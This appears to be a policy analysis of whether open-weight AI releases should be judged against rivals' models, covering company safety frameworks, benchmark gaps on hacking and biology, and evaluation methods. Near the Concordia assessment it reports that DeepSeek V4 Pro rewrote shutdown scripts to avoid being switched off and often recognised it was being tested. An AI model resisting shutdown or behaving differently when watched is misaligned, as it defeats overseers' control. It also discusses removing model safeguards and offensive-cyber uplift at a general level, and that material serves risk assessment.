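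DeepSeek is not among the companies that Ding and Anderson describe as reducing their models' offensive abilities, although the security firm CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. An attacker who finds Hy4 or K3.1 Pro unhelpful can still try a DeepSeek model, or an older model from any of these companies. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says no current method can eliminate the risk.

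Much less is public about biology. Tencent's statement acknowledges biological risks, but all the material it said it had filtered out was about cybersecurity. Alibaba's biological safeguards are in a model that nobody can download. GLM-5.2 attempted every biology task that SaferAI gave it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do harm. The newest Chinese models might be somewhat worse substitutes than their general scores suggest if Meta withheld a model because of its hacking skills. But there is little public evidence that Meta's rivals would leave out knowledge about pathogens that led Meta to withhold a model.

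## Do safety frameworks already set their limits by what rivals have released?

Safety frameworks do this partly, but most start from what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The first shared element it lists is a threshold for dangerous capabilities, which stays the same whatever other companies have published. But several large developers have added provisions that depend on their competitors, and in December 2026 DeepSeek organised a whole policy around comparisons with other models.

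### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a specific route to catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills learning to carry out complex chemical work. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first version on 7 April 2026, defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". By this test, Meta's model isn't essential if the attackers could have managed without it.

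This test permits a great deal. If Meta and Alibaba each had a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, neither model would uniquely enable the attack, since the other would do just as well. The test would therefore give neither company a reason to hold back. A dangerous model could also pass without any rival. If a patient chemist could make the agent from textbooks, a model that cut the work from three years to three weeks would arguably not be essential either. Read strictly, the test rules out only a model that makes possible something nobody could otherwise do, which is true of few tools of any kind.

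The first framework also covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so it did not apply to a model that merely matched its best rival.

Meta dropped most of this in 2026. It now mainly considers whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in it. A model can be a material factor in an attack even if other models would have served equally well. The framework also now covers any model that only matches one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, and any model whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

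Meta still uses the phrase "uniquely enable" in defining its highest risk tier, critical. A model is critical if its release could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release, or if continuing to develop the model could by itself contribute substantially to such a scenario. The phrase matters much less than it did, because a model that helps attackers a lot without being essential to them now falls into the high tier. Meta may release such a model only after showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and an equally dangerous rival no longer exempts it from that requirement.

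Rivals' models could still affect the assessment through the design of the tests. For cyberattacks, Meta asks whether a model would make an attack much cheaper or faster than it could be "absent Frontier AI capabilities", which leaves rivals' leading models out of the baseline. But Meta also uses uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, and it defines the control group as people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". A Meta model similar in ability to Kimi K3.1 Pro will show almost no uplift if the control group can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it might show a lot if the group has only older, weaker models, so the choice of control group could decide which tier the model is placed in.

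The new version is looser in one respect. Its instruction for a critical model has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". When Meta plans to publish weights, it promises to test its safeguards against attackers who can train the model further. This is the right test, and it is hard to pass. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is less reassuring. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a benchmark of dangerous requests, and 40 percent under typical attacks. Since further training can remove nearly all refusals, as it did with gpt-oss, a rate measured before such training is poor evidence about an open-weight model.

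### Clauses about competitors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision had objected to this clause.

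The condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test. Once a rival's dangerous model is public, OpenAI could argue that loosening its own rules adds little risk, and the more dangerous the rival's model, the easier that argument becomes. But the clause also requires OpenAI to stay more protective, which is easy for a model on its own servers and very hard for published weights, because users can strip their safeguards. On a natural reading, then, the clause gives OpenAI some room to relax the rules for its hosted services but very little room to publish dangerous weights in response to a rival's release.

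The Preparedness Framework's wording may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's best-known decisions that autumn did not follow the clause's logic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and said that the pause hurt its competitive position.

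In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under that wording, the company could reconsider if a competitor promised less, even if the competitor had released nothing dangerous. Google DeepMind has since updated the framework.

Anthropic keeps its weights private, so its provision concerns the development of models. It had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had changed this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is close to the futility argument, since a pause when rivals are level with Anthropic only gives them the lead. But the new policy does not require Anthropic to continue. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the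 company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. He added that no security incident had prompted the delay, Business Standard reported.

All these clauses allow a company to loosen its rules but don't require it to. The danger is that several companies rely on each other's behaviour at once. For example, if OpenAI relaxed a requirement because of an xAI release, a company that watches its peers' policies could cite OpenAI's change to justify relaxing its own.

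### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy applies the comparison directly to published weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes a 12-page document called "DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要" (roughly, "Summary of DeepSeek's policy for managing systemic AI risk").

DeepSeek tests each candidate model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. In each area it asks what the model is able to do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release can make the risk acceptable. It then compares the model with two groups of existing models. One group contains open-weight models, and the other contains the most capable models of any kind, including the leading closed ones. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels in each area:

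- L1: the model poses less risk than the strongest model in the open-weight group. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights.
- L2: the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier group. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which assesses how close the remaining risk comes to limits the company has set. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release, and obtain the explicit approval of its ethics committee. Before publishing weights, it has to test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
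- L3: the model matches or exceeds the frontier group. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its red-line analysis shows a margin of safety, which it must document internally.

DeepSeek sets the levels separately for each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model could be at L1 for manipulation and L3 for hacking.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 46 on some scale of hacking ability and the frontier group begins at 58. A DeepSeek model that scores 40 is at L1, and the company can publish it without a red-line analysis. A model that scores 50 is at L2, and one that scores 60 is at L3.

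Suppose Meta has an unreleased model that scores 52. If Meta publishes it, DeepSeek's model, which scores 50, drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs committee approval or a test without guardrails. If Meta withholds it, those checks still apply. Meta's decision therefore changes what DeepSeek has to do before a release, even though neither company has agreed to anything. Whether it also changes what DeepSeek releases depends on how often the committee rejects a release, and there is no record of that yet.

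The policy might not affect DeepSeek's next few models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. If dangerous abilities followed general scores, which they may not, a DeepSeek model could improve a lot and still be at L1. The restrictions would start to matter when DeepSeek caught up with Moonshot.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. When Anthropic or OpenAI improves a closed model, the frontier group moves up, and a DeepSeek model that would have been at L3 last month may now be at L2. This doesn't help attackers who want to run a model privately, because they can't download the closed one. For them, the relevant comparison is the open-weight group.

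The committee that approves L2 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so people who built a model and people who sell it will help to judge it. DeepSeek promises to publish, with each model, a summary of the test results and its reasons for the release. It also commissioned a Chinese safety organisation, 安远AI, to assess one of its models, and 安远AI published the results on 25 November. An outside assessment would be worth more if DeepSeek required one before any decision at L2 or L3.

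### How small steps add up

A limit defined by what others have released can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. For example, five companies might each follow a rule that lets them publish a model if it solves at most two more tasks, on a 100-task hacking test, than the strongest open-weight model already available. If the strongest solves 40 tasks in January, and the companies take turns publishing two models each that year, always at the limit, the strongest will solve 60 by the end of the year.

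| Release | Tasks solved | Rise over the previous best | Rise since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 56 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 20 |

By December the best open-weight model solves 50% more tasks than the best one did in January, yet no company has broken its rule. A difference of two tasks may even be within the test's margin of error, in which case a company could sincerely report that its model was no more capable than the last one.

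Suppose also that a model has to solve 55 tasks before an unskilled criminal can use it to break into a typical hospital. The eighth release, which solves 56, crosses that line. The company behind it added no more to the score than the other four did, and if it had held back, the next company would have published an equivalent model a few weeks later. It could reasonably argue that its own restraint would have achieved little. But everyone's rules allowed the eighth release only because of the seven before it. This is one way the compounding that Bengio and colleagues warn about in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could happen even if every company followed its own policy.

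A stricter rule, under which companies publish only models no more capable than the best already out, would stop published models from becoming more capable if everybody followed it and measured capability perfectly. It would fail if one capable developer didn't follow it. If that developer published a model that solved 60 tasks in March, the limit for all the others would rise to 60 the same day.

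Real policies have this weakness too. Moonshot's aim for cyber capability and OpenAI's biology comparison for gpt-oss both use a baseline that rises as other developers release models.

### The case for comparing with rivals

The main advantage of relative limits is that companies can measure them. Nobody knows the probability that someone will use an AI model to start an epidemic next year, and careful estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. But researchers can give two models the same virology test. If an open-weight model has been available for a year and a new one does worse at every dangerous task, the new one probably adds little danger, and a developer can conclude this without estimating any probabilities. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on company frameworks, argues that relative risk allows meaningful comparisons "even when absolute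 probabilities are uncertain".

GovAI adds that industries such as nuclear energy and transport already use marginal risk, but that measuring it against competitors is unusual. A sensible regulator wouldn't loosen a reactor builder's safety standard because a rival had built a less safe reactor, but an AI developer with a purely relative limit gets a looser standard when a rival releases a riskier model.

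Relative limits also avoid some pointless sacrifices. If Mistral withheld a model that was weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro in every dangerous respect, it would deprive its customers without hindering attackers. Unlike fixed limits, relative limits also adjust as the world changes. A level of hacking skill that looked alarming in 2024 may be less alarming once hospitals and banks have used better models to repair their software.

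Companies can also rewrite their fixed limits. Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" in fourteen months. But it had to publish a new document with a change log showing the old and new wording side by side, so anyone could see the change and object. A relative limit can loosen just as much without a new document or an explanation.

Comparisons with rival models can also falsely reassure governments. A June 2026 report on Chinese models by CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging risk "in absolute terms" by considering what the models can do as well as how far they trail American ones. It finds that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. A ransomware attack that destroys a hospital's patient records does the same harm even if the attackers' model was six months behind the best one.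 CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. These assessments wouldn't depend on the developer, but they would come too late to stop the release of open weights.

### Adding a limit that stays put

The obvious remedy is to use both relative and absolute limits. Suppose the five companies in the example had also ruled out publishing any model that solved more than 50 tasks. The fifth release would have been the last, well short of the level at which hospitals became easy targets. A cap on the total rise since January would have worked the same way, because a limit measured from a fixed baseline is an absolute limit. The relative rule would still help decide which models below the cap need closer examination.

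OpenAI's review of gpt-oss came close to this arrangement because it used both an absolute threshold and a comparison with rivals. DeepSeek's policy also has both. Its comparisons determine how much scrutiny a model gets, while its red lines are meant to mark a level of risk that the company won't accept whatever others have done. According to 程, DeepSeek's risk estimates must also record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions, the severity and likelihood of each harm, and the uncertainty about them. Recording both contributions would let DeepSeek's committee see a climb like the one in the table, but it wouldn't stop the climb unless the committee treated the cumulative figure as a reason to refuse.

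DeepSeek's red lines are the weakest part of this. According to a Bulgarian report on the policy, the company says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Judgement may be the best anyone can do for now, but it is easy to revise, and outsiders can't check a safety margin that a company documents only internally. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify that margin.

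L1 also leaves a gap. If a rival published weights well past DeepSeek's red lines on biology, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be at L1, where the company requires no red-line analysis. DeepSeek does have a general rule against any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and that rule could catch such a model, but only if someone checked it. Requiring a red-line analysis at L1 would close the gap but would add work on models that are mostly harmless.

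## Are models with equal benchmark scores equally dangerous?

If Meta withholds a model because it is too good at hacking, the futility argument works only if a rival model is about as good at hacking. Rivals with similar scores on general tests are much easier to find, and people often treat that as enough. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index in July 2026. The same month, British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to build attacks on them. According to NIST, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

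### The general lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Edwards and Emberson published the estimate on 29 May (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), so it predates both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

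The four-month estimate measures how long ago some closed model had the same overall score. The gap may not be four months at every skill, and other tests give different results. On questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data for a general gap of four to eight months.

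A model's ranking also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported results that put it level with closed models about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had picked the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks can overstate it, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret sometimes run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may run them badly.

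### The lag on hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most direct measurement for hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

AISI tested the models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or reverse-engineering a program. They ranged from tasks a data analyst could do to ones that usually require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps from first entry to the end. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about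 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

CAISI published its own comparison the same month in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The results of the two institutes fit together reasonably well:

| Open model | Tester | Test | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
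| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

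In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by less in hacking than overall. A developer that used the overall lag to judge how well GLM-5.2 could replace its own model for hackers would have underestimated it.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulated network also has no defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also doesn't claim to know whether open models will soon repeat the jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

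Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, did better on both tests that the two institutes ran together. It scored 32 percent on the V8 flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

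A separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack through repeated setbacks, while GLM-5.2 often got no further than scouting the target or an early break-in. Neither model had a verified success on Irregular's hardest set.

Whether Kimi K3 could replace a withheld American model therefore depends on what the attacker wants to do. It might be good enough to break into a neglected office network, at least some of the time, but it is a poor substitute for someone who needs a working attack on a modern browser.

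### Equal on exams, unequal at hacking

CAISI's tables make it possible to compare general and dangerous abilities directly. These are some of its scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Competition maths (OTIS AIME) | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
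| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 |
| Building attacks on V8 flaws | 21 | Not tested | 38 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 score about the same on the science questions, but Opus 4.8 scores almost twice as high at building cyberattacks. Models now score close to the maximum on the science questions, so those questions can no longer distinguish good models from better ones, though the hacking tests still can.

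The two open models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are similar on everything except hacking. GLM-5.2 leads by seven points on the hacking puzzles. In AISI's simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while V4 Pro got less far than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. Withholding a model as good at attacking networks as GLM-5.2 would not be pointless merely because V4 Pro was available and did equally well on exams.

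CAISI's method of calculating overall ability helps show what the second premise assumes. CAISI adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing, and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i*, and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

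On that scale GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times better, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance at some task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The formula gives each model a single ability score, θ, so two models with the same θ have the same predicted chance of success on every task, whether it is a geometry problem or a cyberattack. Anyone who infers equal danger from equal general scores makes the same simplification. CAISI partly avoids it by calculating a separate figure for hacking, which let it find that GLM-5.2's general and hacking lags differ.

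### Biology and the other dangers

There are fewer comparisons for biology. The best-known is still the worst-case test of gpt-oss from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model further on biology tasks, with web browsing, and on hacking puzzles. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model on tests of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

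The closed model, o3, scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gpt-oss-120b scores 141. That gap is not much smaller than the 2026 average between open and closed models, yet the two models scored almost the same on these biology tests. The tests may have been too easy to separate them, and answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Still, a developer that relied on the index gap would have underestimated how well an open model could substitute for o3 on these tests.

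SaferAI's tests found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which gives no scores. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 is shaky because that model's refusals cut the test short.

The broadest recent comparison is Concordia AI (安远AI)'s *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say over the results. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro in five areas: cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran the tests with and without added guardrails.

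V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open model and the best closed model in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could help troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but did not lead in that area. Under the policy DeepSeek announced eight days later, these results would probably have put the model at L1, the least restricted level.

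it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) describes the same version as uneven on general benchmarks but impressive at detecting security vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict Concordia, since a model can be better at hacking than its general scores suggest and still trail Kimi K3.

Concordia also warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". When its testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The shutdown figures need some caution because V4 Pro often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

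*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August version of V4 Pro was much safer than the April one, but the improvement depends on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around. An attacker without much skill might get more out of a weaker model than a stronger one if the weaker model is easier to misuse.

### Why the two kinds of ability come apart

Differences in training data are part of the explanation. A model learns most of what it knows from the text it sees at the start of training, so two models can do equally well on a general exam even if one was trained on thousands of virology papers and the other on very few. Developers can create this difference on purpose by filtering out hazardous material.

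Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But when OpenAI's researchers filtered the training data for gpt-oss, it made little difference. Casper and colleagues think success may depend on the details of the method, and developers rarely publish how much they removed. A filter could also miss hazardous text in languages its makers didn't test, and a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. A developer's statement that it filtered biology data is therefore weak evidence about what the model knows.

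Hacking skills are harder to filter out than knowledge of pathogens. Most chatbot customers never need to know how to grow a pathogen, but many want help writing code and finding mistakes in it, and attackers need some of the same skills. Even after Moonshot's filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than K3.

Distillation could also make a rival look closer than it is. If Moonshot trained a model on an American model's answers, the new model would copy the skills those answers display. American companies try to block answers that help with attacks, so there would be fewer of those to copy. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on attacks. This is plausible, but the test scores alone can't confirm it.

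The test set-up can change a model's score. CAISI got results 5 to 10 percent higher on its maths tests when it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on the V8 flaws in CAISI's July assessment and 24 percent in the comparison with Kimi K3, so a three-point gap between two models on that test could easily come from the settings.

Attackers also have to run the model. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so a criminal may prefer to run a weaker model at home rather than rent a server whose owner might ask how it is being used.

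Cost matters in a similar way, because an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that a full attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent in ten more tries and about 90 percent in 22. Repetition doesn't help if the model can't do one of the steps, and it helps less against a real company, whose security staff may notice the first failure.

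Two open models with equal benchmark scores can differ in how easily fine-tuning makes them dangerous. If one merely refuses to discuss pathogens and the other never learned about them, a few days of training may be enough to make the first useful to an attacker. The attacker would have to teach the second virology, which takes data and expertise as well as computing power. Casper and colleagues expect that people can undo any safeguard with enough data and effort, so developers can only hope to make it harder.

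### How to compare two open models fairly

Suppose Mistral has a model that knows a lot about pathogens, and wants to know whether it would achieve anything by withholding it now that GLM-5.3 is available. A fair comparison would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the attacker. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that adds nothing for a trained virologist may add a lot for a chemistry student.
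2. Choose the tests before seeing any results, and include some that have never been public. Otherwise the model that saw more of the questions in training will win.
3. Run both sets of weights on the tester's own machines. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.
4. Give both models the same tools and the same number of tokens. Then repeat the tests with the same amount of money, since an attacker has a budget in dollars.
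5. Strip the refusals from both models and train both on the dangerous task, within the budget of the attacker from step 1.
6. Read the records of the tests. Concordia checked whether V4 Pro had recognised a test, declined a task or looked up the answer.
7. Report the difference with its margin of error, and report how the same attacker would do with a search engine and no model.

Testers most often leave out the fifth step. CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters but left every model's own refusals in place, so its scores are a lower limit on what a determined attacker could get from them. Concordia queried the models through an API, which doesn't show what further training could add. AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The published lags may therefore be a little too long.

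In a close case, the conclusion could depend on the margin of error. On CAISI's 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2's standard error is about 3 points. If V4 Pro's is similar, the seven-point gap between the two models is less than two standard errors of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Mistral would need more than 285 tasks to call its model and GLM-5.3 equal, because a small test can miss a real difference.

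### What attackers have done with open models

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also cite research that identified open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

CrowdStrike's October 2026 report describes hackers who used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. They probably weren't using the most capable open model available, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro was well behind GLM-5.2 at attacking a network in AISI's tests. They may have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap or because they already knew how to use it.

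This evidence only partly supports the futility argument. It suggests that some attackers will settle for a good-enough model, so a company that withholds a slightly better one may not stop them. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek's model would be enough for attackers with harder tasks, such as finding a new exploit for a browser. It also doesn't show what these hackers would have managed with other tools, which is needed to estimate how much harm the release added.

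There is probably more misuse than the public cases show. When a criminal runs a model on his own server, investigators may learn of it only if he leaves traces on a victim's network.

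## Do rivals' releases depend on what one developer does?

The futility argument rests on the assumption that rivals such as Alibaba and Moonshot will publish the same models on the same dates whatever Meta does. This could be wrong because rivals build on Meta's weights, feel pressure to publish when Meta does, or follow Meta when it holds back.

### Building on Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT by further training an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues. It also reported that researchers linked to AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

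Meta replied that its terms forbid military use, so this use was unauthorised. That was true, but Meta can't enforce its terms against an army that already has the model's weights. Meta also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI, which is close to the futility argument.

Meta was probably right about ChatBIT. When the researchers published their work in mid-2024, they could already download Alibaba's Qwen models, which were better than an early Llama, particularly in Chinese. It also isn't clear that ChatBIT worked well. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, doubted that so few dialogues could have added much.

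A year earlier, Llama would have been much harder to replace. Meta announced the first version on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked them on 3 March (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Meta tried to take the copies down, then released Llama 2 openly in July. Few models of similar quality were available that spring, so the leak probably let many people start work months earlier. Meta's first attempt at restraint lasted a week, because withholding weights only works if the company can keep them secure.

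01.AI, a Chinese startup, used Llama's architecture (the arrangement of layers inside a model) for its Yi models in November 2023, but trained its own weights. Withholding Llama's weights would not have stopped 01.AI from using the architecture, because Meta had described it in a paper, and most of its parts came from earlier published research. Copying Llama was convenient mainly because much software already worked with it.

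The DeepSeek case comes closest to a controlled comparison. In January 2025, alongside R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, two built on Llama and four on Qwen. In DeepSeek's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen did about as well at maths and coding as the 70-billion-parameter one based on Llama. Without Llama, DeepSeek would have published four models instead of six, and few users would have been much worse off.

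Llama is even easier to replace now. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, against 27,000 on Llama. Chinese developers also borrow from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, used an architecture close to DeepSeek's V3. Alibaba and Moonshot would lose very little that they build on if Meta withheld its next model, but far more developers would have to change their plans if Alibaba or DeepSeek stopped publishing.

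Earlier releases may also have helped create some of today's rivals. Tencent put DeepSeek's models into its consumer products soon after R1 and began to release more of its own that May. Xiaomi, Meituan and the video site Bilibili had mostly built applications on other companies' models. Hugging Face says that training their own became practical once they could get strong reasoning cheaply from open models. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the earlier releases were the cause. But if it's right, some of the companies that could now replace a withheld model develop models partly because others released theirs.

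### Reactions to DeepSeek R1

R1 is a good test of competitive pressure because it surprised almost everyone. Some of the companies whose open releases people often list as reactions to R1 were already publishing weights before it came out.

| Company | Before R1 (20 January 2025) | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No open-weight language model since 2019 | Altman calls for a new approach on 31 January; gpt-oss in August |
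| Baidu | Chief executive argues for closed models | Announces on 14 February that it will open Ernie 4.5; publishes it in June |
| Moonshot | Leading Kimi models closed | Kimi K2 in July |
| Z.ai | Had published smaller models since 2023 | GLM-4.5 in July |
| MiniMax | Published a large model days earlier | MiniMax M2 in October |

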